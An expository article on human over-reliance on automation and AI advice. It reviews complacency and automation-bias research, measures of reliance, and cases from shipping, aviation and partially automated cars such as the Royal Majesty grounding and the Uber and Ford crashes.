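# Over-reliance on automation and AI: complacency, human-machine teams and cognitive forcing functions

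## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on automation means following a machine when it is wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, first observed it in cockpits, on ships' bridges and in factory control rooms, and now also study it among doctors, drivers and users of AI systems. It mostly involves reliable machines, because people soon learn to check a device that fails every day but have little reason to check one that fails once in several years.

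On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from heading and speed without allowing for wind or current. It chirped for one second and displayed the letters DR and SOL on a small screen in the chart room, behind the bridge console. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions, and the map on the console kept showing the ship on its planned route while wind and sea pushed it west-southwest. About 34 hours into the voyage, the ship ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. The grounding injured nobody and cost about $7 million.

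The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes how experienced officers missed the error in clear weather. Every hour they plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the screen. They also relied on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the satellite signal was lost, both calculations used the same heading and speed data, so the alarm could not sound. A separate radio-navigation receiver, Loran-C, showed the right position at the site of the grounding, but the second officer regarded it as a backup for when the GPS failed and did not know that the GPS had failed.

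The officers were, in the NTSB's phrase, "sailing the map display", and they also failed to act on evidence from outside the ship. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar about where he expected the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but he did not confirm it by eye, and it probably marked a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. When lookouts reported red lights, and then blue and white water dead ahead, he took no action.

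In their statement of probable cause, the investigators cited the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge system as well as the crew. The GPS receiver had marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read the mark. The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, so the officers had reason to trust it, but they had no routine for detecting when it was no longer reliable.

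### Watching a machine and taking its advice

Research on over-reliance covers two roles for people. In one, the machine acts and a person watches for failures, as the officers watched the autopilot. In the other, the machine advises and a person decides, as when a program marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray and a doctor makes the diagnosis.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes call for, so that its failures are noticed late or not at all. It is the characteristic failing of people who monitor automation. Nobody can check everything, so rarely checking a reliable machine is not in itself a fault. Automation bias is more typical of people who take advice from a machine, and means using its output as a substitute for seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. The two jobs overlap in practice, and so do the failings. In the earlier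 example, not reading the Loran-C was complacency, and relying on the map instead of sighting the buoy was automation bias.

Either can lead to an omission error, which is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, or a commission error, which is acting on wrong advice from the machine. The second officer's inaction as the ship neared the shoal was an omission error. A programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole makes a commission error.

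Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting the machine's output when it is right. Both are behaviors. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude. The two often differ. For example, someone short of time may accept the output of a system they do not much trust.

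### Bainbridge's ironies

Twelve years before the grounding, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the officers' position in *Ironies of Automation*. She began with the designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. Such a designer still leaves people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. In an industrial plant, these tasks are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people badly placed to do either.

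Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Monitoring therefore requires an alarm, and somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The hourly plotting on the Royal Majesty is a clear example. Even a tireless monitor would face another difficulty. The plant uses a computer because it does the job better than the operator, with more variables and at greater speed, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, since if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what it is worth in checking them.

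Taking over is also hard because manual skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge less well when they seldom need it. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly lacks that understanding. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than average despite having had less practice. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Her last irony is therefore that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in human training.

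This is more an argument than a set of measurements, and some parts of it apply more widely than others. The claim that a human monitor cannot check the computer is strongest where the computer works fast and by fully specified rules, as in process control. A doctor with one flagged X-ray has time to look at the film, so the obstacle is more likely to be verification cost, the time and effort needed to find out whether a machine's output is right. The point about practice applies to the doctor too, because it does not depend on the machine's speed.

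### Misuse, disuse and levels of automation

Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Evidently, people can also rely on automation too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named these opposite errors misuse and disuse, terms that much of the field still uses. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, and they found that false alarms were a common cause. They used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can produce both misuse and disuse.

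Efforts to reduce misuse need to account for disuse, because frequent warnings that a machine may be wrong could lead people to reject it when it is right. The net effect might well be harmful.

Automation is a matter of degree. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a scale of ten levels. At the first level the person does everything. At the fifth the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the sixth it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At the tenth it decides and acts without the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied the idea of levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a diagnostic program may automate nearly all of the analysis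 and none of the treatment. Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to choose the level for each function partly by its effects on the person, including complacency and loss of skill.

The level of automation also affects which human error causes harm. When the computer needs approval, its mistake takes effect only if somebody approves it, which is a commission error. One level up, the computer acts unless somebody vetoes the action, so its mistake takes effect if nobody responds.

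### Counting over-reliance

To measure over-reliance, researchers need a set of questions to which they know the right answers and on which the machine is sometimes wrong. The over-reliance rate is the share of the machine's wrong answers that the person follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right answers that the person rejects. Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with advice from a machine that is right on 80 of them.

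| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the machine when it is right (80 cases) | 76 | 68 |
| Follows the machine when it is wrong (20 cases) | 12 | 4 |
| Under-reliance | 4/80 = 5% | 12/80 = 15% |
| Over-reliance | 12/20 = 60% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Final accuracy | (76 + 8)/100 = 84% | (68 + 16)/100 = 84% |

Both score 84%, which is better than the machine's 80%. Judged by accuracy they are equals, yet Ana accepts three wrong answers in five and Ben one in five. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the machine is right, *U* the under-reliance rate and *O* the over-reliance rate. In a yes-or-no task, where rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one,

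accuracy = *a*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *O*).

Over-reliance lowers the overall score only in cases where the machine is wrong, which have weight 1 − *a*, so its effect shrinks as the machine improves. If the machine is right 99 times in 100, a person who accepts all its answers scores 99% but has an over-reliance rate of 100%. Accepting everything may be sensible where mistakes do little harm, but it is a worse policy where the one error could be a missed tumour or shoal.

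*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows the same thing in an experiment with real participants, some of whom received written explanations with the AI's advice. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance, which combines following right advice with overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants still let most of the AI's errors through, correcting 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with explanations, a difference well within chance.

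Ana's 60% may include errors she would have made without the machine. To find out, researchers can ask for her own answer first, then show her the advice and let her revise. Suppose she starts out wrong on 7 of the machine's 20 errors and keeps those answers. On the other 13 she starts out right, keeps her answer on 8 and switches to the machine's wrong answer on 5. Her relative self-reliance, the share of such cases in which she keeps her right answer, is 8/13, or 62%. The companion measure, relative AI reliance, is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to the machine's answer when the machine is right. If Ana starts out wrong on 20 of the 80 cases the machine gets right and switches on 16 of them, hers is 80%.

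Some researchers count only a switch from a right answer to a wrong one as over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does so because reliance can't be inferred when the first answer and the advice already agree. On that definition Ana's rate is 5/13, or 38%. The 60% is useful to a hospital checking how often machine errors get past its doctors, while the 38% is useful to a psychologist studying how often the machine induces errors.

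Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. These studies may understate everyday over-reliance, because answering first makes participants think about the case, which a busy person at work may not do. The results are also limited because 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants or crowd workers, and 7 simulated the AI.

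Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had 0.3% to 32.9% higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only the features behind the advice. Their relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than that of people who saw no explanation. A single average of the two measures would have obscured these opposite effects, although the ranges are wide and the size of each effect is uncertain.

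People can also rely on a machine about as often as they should, but on the wrong occasions. If someone rejects exactly 20 of the 100 answers from the machine in the table, the amount looks right. But if they pick the 20 at random, about 16 of them will be right answers, and accuracy drops to 68%, lower than if they had accepted every answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the two kinds of loss. Discrimination loss is the gap between a person's score and that of an ideal decision-maker who follows the machine equally often but always picks the best cases for it. Reliance loss is the gap between that ideal decision-maker and one who is also free to choose how often to follow the machine. Telling people to trust the machine less can address only reliance loss.

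All of these measures assume a piece of advice that a person can choose whether to follow. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the machine's figure divided by the gap between that figure and their first estimate. Someone who goes from 100 to 150 after advice of 200 has a weight of 0.5. These measures fit chatbot conversations less well. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an answer may be partly right, that influence builds up over many turns, and that requests for personal advice often have no correct answer to score against. They propose measuring how much of the machine's text remains in the user's final draft and recording whether people open the sources behind an answer. Where right answers exist, experimenters can plant errors and see who catches them.

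## How attention drifts from a reliable machine

People who miss a machine's failure are usually doing several jobs at once, and have seldom decided to stop watching the machine. A manual job needs constant correction, so neglect of it shows within seconds. An automated job that runs well gives them nothing to do, and each check that finds nothing wrong is another reason to put off the next. If the machine then fails quietly while they are busy with something else, nobody notices. Experimenters can test this account by planting failures and varying people's other tasks.

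### Three tasks on one screen

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known test, which had 40 participants in two experiments. In the first, each person had three tasks on one computer screen: keeping a drifting target centred with a joystick, pumping fuel between tanks to hold the two main ones at a set level, and watching four gauges for faults. The computer did most of the fault-watching.

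An earlier report on 24 adults, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the procedure. A pointer moved away from the middle of its gauge sixteen times every ten minutes. Normally a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, the red light stayed off, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

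In one experiment, people did a joystick task and a fuel task while a computer watched for faults. For one group the computer's reliability stayed constant, at 14 of every 16 faults caught (87.5%) for half the group and 9 of 16 (56.25%) for the rest. For the other group it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. The constant-reliability group detected 33% of the faults the computer missed, against 82% for the variable-reliability group. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes but did in every later block. Both had been good at spotting faults in practice, when they did all three tasks by hand. They also did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks throughout, so the better monitors had not neglected their other work.

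In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to monitor, and they detected nearly every failure whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them only when other tasks competed for their attention.

If a computer catches 87.5% of faults and its supervisor catches a third of the rest, about 8 faults in 100 get past both. If the supervisor catches 82% of the rest, about 2 in 100 do.

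Among people with automation of constant reliability, those with the 87.5% computer did no worse than those with the 56.25% computer, which surprised the researchers and fits the simple account badly. Even when the computer missed 7 faults in 16, people failed to catch most of the ones it missed. The researchers favoured an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who had argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and do not revise it while the device keeps behaving the same way. On that reading, complacency comes from unchanging behaviour at least as much as from high reliability. But both computers were far less reliable than anything in an airliner, so the experiment is weak evidence about the difference between a good machine and an almost perfect one.

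The researchers also switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes without telling anyone. The constant group began to catch more faults but still caught fewer than the variable group.

### A null result, and the first failure

An earlier study had looked for the same effect and mostly failed to find it. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. One of their tasks was to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half of the students had an aid that announced such pairs but missed two, one in the first half-hour and one near the end. With two pairs for each of the 20 students in a group, the aided group had 40 chances to catch what the aid missed and caught 35, compared with 36 for the unaided group on the same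 pairs.

Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students had stayed alert because they took their role as backup seriously. The result also agrees with the second gauge experiment, since the students had only one display to watch and no manual task that needed constant correction. They also had longer to respond than people in the gauge task, because a pair of aircraft stayed at the same altitude for 90 seconds, whereas a gauge fault lasted ten. Aided students took 28 seconds on average to notice the first pair that the aid missed, twice as long as unaided students. In the gauge task, most delays of that length would have counted as misses.

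Aided students were slower than unaided students on the first missed pair (28.2 versus 14.1 seconds), but not significantly slower on the last (26.0 versus 23.9 seconds). The gap narrowed mostly because unaided students slowed down after two hours of comparing altitudes, while aided students barely sped up. So although the result looks like the first-failure effect, in which people cope worst with a machine's first failure, before they have any experience of it going wrong, the times suggest a different explanation.

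Repeated failures teach participants to expect more, so a better test has the machine fail only once. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) ran the three-task simulation with a single automation failure in a half-hour session. Many participants missed it, and more missed it when it came in the last ten minutes than when it came in the first ten. A single failure is closer to working life than sixteen faults every ten minutes. The officers of the Royal Majesty, for example, had to notice one failure after years without any.

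Professionals also become complacent. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) found that instrument-rated pilots in a simulator missed more engine faults when an automated alerting system monitored the engine than when they monitored it themselves. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft, then had it miss one. Fewer controllers found that conflict than when they worked without the aid. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it.

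### Looking without noticing

Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded where the controllers looked, and found that those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often with the aid than without it. The obvious remedy would be to put the information where people are already looking.

In the three-task simulation, Duley and colleagues (1997) laid the gauges over the joystick task, so that anyone tracking the target also had the gauges in view. Participants still missed failures of the automation. Evidently, a person can have a gauge in full view and not take in what it shows.

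In the radar experiment, three Xs sometimes replaced an aircraft's altitude, a change students could see at a glance. They missed none of these and noticed them just as fast at the end of two hours as at the start. Over the same period, unaided students' average time to spot two aircraft at the same altitude rose from about 20 seconds in the first hour to 30 in the second. These results similarly suggest that students were still scanning the screen but had become worse at comparing the numbers, a change that a camera tracking their eyes might not have detected.

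### Dekker's objection

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004), researchers in safety and human factors, argued in *Human factors and folk models* that complacency is a folk label rather than an explanation. An investigator who says a pilot missed a warning because of "complacency" has only renamed the problem, since the word names no mechanism. The label is also hard to refute, because if the only sign of complacency is that somebody missed something, every miss confirms it.

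The objection is reasonable when applied to the older usage of "complacency". The coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reports defined it as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", but nobody can observe self-satisfaction in an incident report. Parasuraman and his colleagues, who noted this definition in 1992, conceded that the term was still poorly defined.

In reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) argued that researchers had since tied the concept to behavior they could measure and predict. Experimenters can count detections and glances, and can find no complacency where the theory predicts it, as happened when the gauges were the only task. It is still hard to say how much checking would have been enough. Checking less can be rational when failures are rare or do little harm, and even someone who checks as often as they should will miss a failure now and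 then, so a miss alone does not prove complacency.

The gauge experiment partly answers Dekker and Hollnagel's objection, even though the experimenters did not calculate an ideal rate of checking. The variable group caught far more failures than the constant group without doing worse on the other two tasks, which suggests that the constant group could have done so too, perhaps with more effort. I think the objection largely fails in the laboratory, where the experimenter has a comparison group, but much of it still applies to accident investigation, where there is none.

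### Supervised cars

In partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. Supervision is a single task, but drivers add others. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), numerous studies have found that drivers using partial automation handle phones and other devices more, and look away for longer, than when they drive by hand.

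In one comparison, a manufacturer's later system, which steered for longer without a break, led drivers to disengage considerably more than its earlier one did. Drivers stay more engaged in cars that share the steering with them and hold the lane a little less exactly. They can feel the imperfection, which may keep them attentive, as changing reliability did for the people monitoring gauges.

De Waard and colleagues (1999) used a driving simulator to test how people respond when automation fails. Participants rode in an automated car until another vehicle moved in front and the automation did not respond. About half of them failed to take back control.

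On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running the company's own automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data and from a camera facing the operator. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded her previous positions with each change, so it never predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid reacting to false alarms, Uber had designed the system to wait one second before braking hard, and not to brake hard at all if the crash could no longer be avoided by then. Uber had also turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, so the operator was the only remaining safeguard.

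She had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact, looked up again about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver could have seen the woman when the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time.

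The working conditions resemble those of the experiments. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company had once put two operators in each car but had removed the second, which gave the remaining one more to do and left no colleague to see what she was doing. Uber had camera footage of its operators but rarely reviewed it.

### Driver assistance and driver monitoring

Uber paid its operator to watch the road. The far more numerous owners of ordinary cars with partial automation have no such duty to an employer. In April 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a role. According to InsideEVs, the agency examined 956 crashes and sorted 467 of them by pattern. In 211 of those, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even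 though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Tesla had by then recalled every car with Autopilot, mainly through a software update, to strengthen the controls that keep drivers engaged. The regulator promptly opened a second inquiry to determine whether the remedy worked. Bloomberg Tax reported in *Tesla Autopilot Probed by US After 20 Crashes in Four Months* that one reason was 20 crashes in cars that already had the update.

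Tesla's Autopilot at first monitored drivers' engagement by measuring the force of their hands on the wheel, which is poor evidence of attention. In a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, the system had detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was on. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes gives more direct evidence. Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, has one on the steering column. If the driver looks away from the road for 5 seconds, the car gives an alert, then increasingly urgent ones, and finally brakes.

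In February and March 2024, two Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles per hour, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Neither the cars nor the drivers braked. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles per hour because it feared false alarms, and the owner's manual did not mention this limit. In both cases, the driver of a car just ahead had swerved around the stationary vehicle.

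The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. The camera system recorded the last five seconds as follows.

| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Console screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Console screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Console screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver watched the road for one second in five, and the system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Any glance at the road of 0.2 seconds or more reset the system's five-second timer, although a 0.2-second glance is too short to recognise a stopped car at night. He had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB calculated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away.

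In Philadelphia the camera recorded the driver as looking through the windshield throughout the last five seconds. A still image showed her holding what was probably a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators asked another person to look at a phone held in the same position in a similar car, and the system consistently recorded him as looking at the road.

Camera monitoring can catch a long glance at the floor or the console, and it did prompt both drivers in the half-minute before they crashed. But this version could not add up short glances or tell a phone from the road behind it. Better designs have at least been specified. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, requires cars with top ratings to alert the driver after 3 seconds of looking away, or after 10 seconds in total within any 30. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The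 San Antonio driver would probably have had another warning under that rule.

He might still not have acted on it. Even a perfect eye tracker measures only gaze, and the results with the overlaid gauges suggested that people can look at something and fail to respond. The NTSB cites work by Victor and colleagues (2018) on drivers who saw a hazard ahead and did nothing because they expected the car to deal with it. We also can't tell from the two Ford crashes how many others the camera prevented, because there is no crash to investigate when a driver looks up in time. The investigators considered Ford's combination of camera and wheel sensor an improvement on wheel sensors alone.

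### What accident reports can prove

A good investigation can establish what happened to within a fraction of a second and prove that a particular weakness exists. The San Antonio investigation showed that a driver can look away for most of half a minute and still count as attentive just before impact.

Causes are harder to establish. Saying that automation made a driver inattentive implies that the same driver would have paid more attention without it, and a single crash has no comparison group to test that. People also look at phones and navigation screens when they drive by hand. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was going about 27 miles per hour over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB listed over-reliance among several factors that may have interacted, which seems right, but no one can say how much each contributed. In some earlier cases, investigators inferred that the driver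 had disengaged because he did not respond to an obvious hazard, which is the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel criticized. The Tempe finding is much better supported, because there was video of the operator and a record of what her phone was playing.

Accident reports are even less useful for estimating rates, because a count of crashes means little without the miles driven, and the count itself is unreliable. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. The NTSB concluded that the federal database of such crashes is probably incomplete. The reports therefore cannot show whether partial automation makes driving more or less dangerous overall.

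Finally, investigators choose which causes to emphasize. The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Tempe crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, and listed Uber's inadequate measures against automation complacency as a contributing factor. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, called this ordering highly surprising because the board had accepted that people are bad at monitoring automation. The board's recommendations focused more on the employer and regulators, with all six addressed to the federal regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of state motor-vehicle officials, or Uber.

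## How machine advice displaces judgement: pilots and laboratory tasks

Drivers who hit a stopped vehicle under partial automation have often not been watching the road, but a pilot who reads an engine-fire warning is paying attention, at least to the warning. The pilot may still shut down the engine without checking the other instruments that show whether the warning is right. Because those instruments are available and shutting down a healthy engine is a serious mistake, researchers have used engine faults to study how far advice replaces a pilot's own check.

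In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave crews in a simulator conflicting signs about which of two engines was more badly damaged. Some crews used a paper checklist, while others used an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft and recommended shutting down the wrong engine. With the electronic checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% with paper. Because some crews made the mistake without the bad advice, the signs can't have been easy to read, and the advice accounts only for the difference of 50 percentage points.

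*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes a later simulation in which pilots received a false engine fire warning that no other instrument supported. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Every pilot shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Of these pilots, 67% also remembered seeing at least one supporting sign, though there had been none.

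It is unclear whether these pilots misread their instruments at the time or later remembered signs that were not there. Either way, pilots' own reports are poor evidence of whether they cross-checked a warning. The 100% figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary flight, because pilots in a simulator expect emergencies and have good reason to believe a fire warning.

### Three proposed causes

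Psychologists have proposed three causes of automation bias. One is that people accept the machine's advice to save effort, because checking several instruments is work and the advice is usually right.

People may also treat the computer as an authority that knows more than they do, so they may follow its advice even when they have seen evidence against it.

The remaining explanation is that people feel less responsible when they share a task. The resulting drop in effort, called social loafing, is well established in groups of people. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, cites an experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. She suggested that sharing a task with a computer can have the same effect.

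These explanations predict different results. If people are saving effort, the bias should shrink when the contrary evidence is already in front of them. If they are deferring to a machine they consider superior, the bias should persist even then. If they feel less responsible, errors should be most common among people who think the machine has taken over the job.

### When the gauges are always right

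Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared how people with and without an automated aid responded to the same events. In a simple flight simulator, 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the right button. Half of the students had an aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

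The aid missed six of 100 events and gave wrong directions on another six. Students with the aid failed to respond to 41% of the events it missed, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid followed its wrong directions about 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

The averages in Skitka's report also allow a comparison over the whole session.

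| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid missed the event or was wrong (12 events) | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. According to the published abstract, the students without the aid outperformed the others, but that is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid averaged about 0.13 more correct responses on each event it got right and about 0.52 fewer on each one it got wrong. If they had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have raised their total as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. This calculation treats all events as equally important, which would be a bad assumption in a real cockpit.

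On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain why they followed it. A stronger clue to their reasons is that students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. The correlation for believing that the aid made them more accurate was 0.59. But there were only about 40 students in the group, and they answered these questions after the flights. Someone who had followed the aid throughout might well have said that it had taken over responsibility, whatever their original reason for following it.

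If people loaf when they share a task with a machine, a human colleague might keep them alert or make them loaf more. Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, and found no difference in omission or commission errors. This is weak evidence, because the second member of each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to do. Telling students that they must verify every direction made no significant difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages. Teaching them about both kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong directions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions.

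### Checking without noticing

Skitka also looked for deference to computers in three written scenarios, about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power plant. In each, a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and students chose which to follow after reading how reliable each was. They showed no overall preference for the computer, averaging 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer). Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had followed wrong directions because they did not check the gauges, not because they read them and then discounted them.

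That is good evidence against a blanket faith in computers, but the students had both reliabilities printed on a page, with no joystick to control and no time pressure. They also showed a different bias in the power plant scenario, where they tended to side with whichever source called for a shutdown, computer or gauges. A preference for action may therefore explain part of the response to a false fire warning, which calls for action when the other instruments call for none.

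Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and recorded what they checked. When something broke, an automated aid gave 42 of the students a diagnosis, which they could verify by opening the relevant readings. The experimenters warned them to verify every diagnosis. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

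Only 7 of the 18 had skipped a necessary reading, and the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down over the contradictory readings, while those who missed it spent no longer on each than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and his colleagues suspected that the students who missed the error had looked at the readings without taking them in, as people apparently did when experimenters superimposed the gauges on the joystick task.

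In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation just after the decision and asked each student what they had checked and seen. The results suggested that some people make the error because they check too little, others check without taking in what they see, and others notice the contradiction but follow the machine anyway.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish morally between people who never consult the contrary evidence, whom they consider negligent, and people who know of it but defer to the machine. Someone who opens every reading without taking any of them in fits neither description well.

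Saving effort explains the first two routes reasonably well, if effort includes thinking about a reading as well as fetching it. Deference explains the third. Jovchevski and colleagues note that early work by Skitka's group found that belief in the superiority of computers predicted compliance strongly when all the evidence was easy to see, but only weakly when the evidence took more work to find. Apparently people's opinion of the machine matters most after they have looked at the evidence, which many never do.

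### Being told what to do

Advice can describe the situation or recommend an action, and a wrong recommendation may do more damage than a wrong description. Aircraft icing is a clear test because ice can stall either the wings or the tail, and the two recoveries are nearly opposite. The pilot lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall but pulls back on the controls to recover from a tail stall, so acting on the wrong diagnosis can make the stall worse.

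Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid. The others used a simulated "smart icing system", nine with a status display that showed where the ice was and nine with a command display that showed how to respond. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe the idea behind such a system as using the whole aircraft as an ice sensor, by measuring how ice changes its performance and control.

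When the information was right, pilots with either display stalled less often than pilots with no aid. When it was wrong, they stalled more often, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the display. Wrong information did the most harm with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. One plausible reason the command display did more harm is that it tells pilots how to respond. Pilots who know only where the ice is supposed to be still have to work out a response, and may notice along the way that the aircraft is not behaving as it should.

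Each group had only nine pilots, so a few unusual people could have shifted the result. McGuirl and Sarter's follow-up, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, reproduced it only in part and also tested a display of the system's confidence.

Experiments have also varied the degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more of a given function or takes on later functions, such as choosing and carrying out an action. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, summarises a meta-analysis of these experiments by Onnasch and colleagues (2014). As the degree of automation rose, people performed better while the automation worked and worse when it failed, which Wickens compares to a taller tree falling harder. They also tended to know less about what was going on, but this effect was weak,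 and Wickens cautions that the correlation does not prove that knowing less caused the worse performance.

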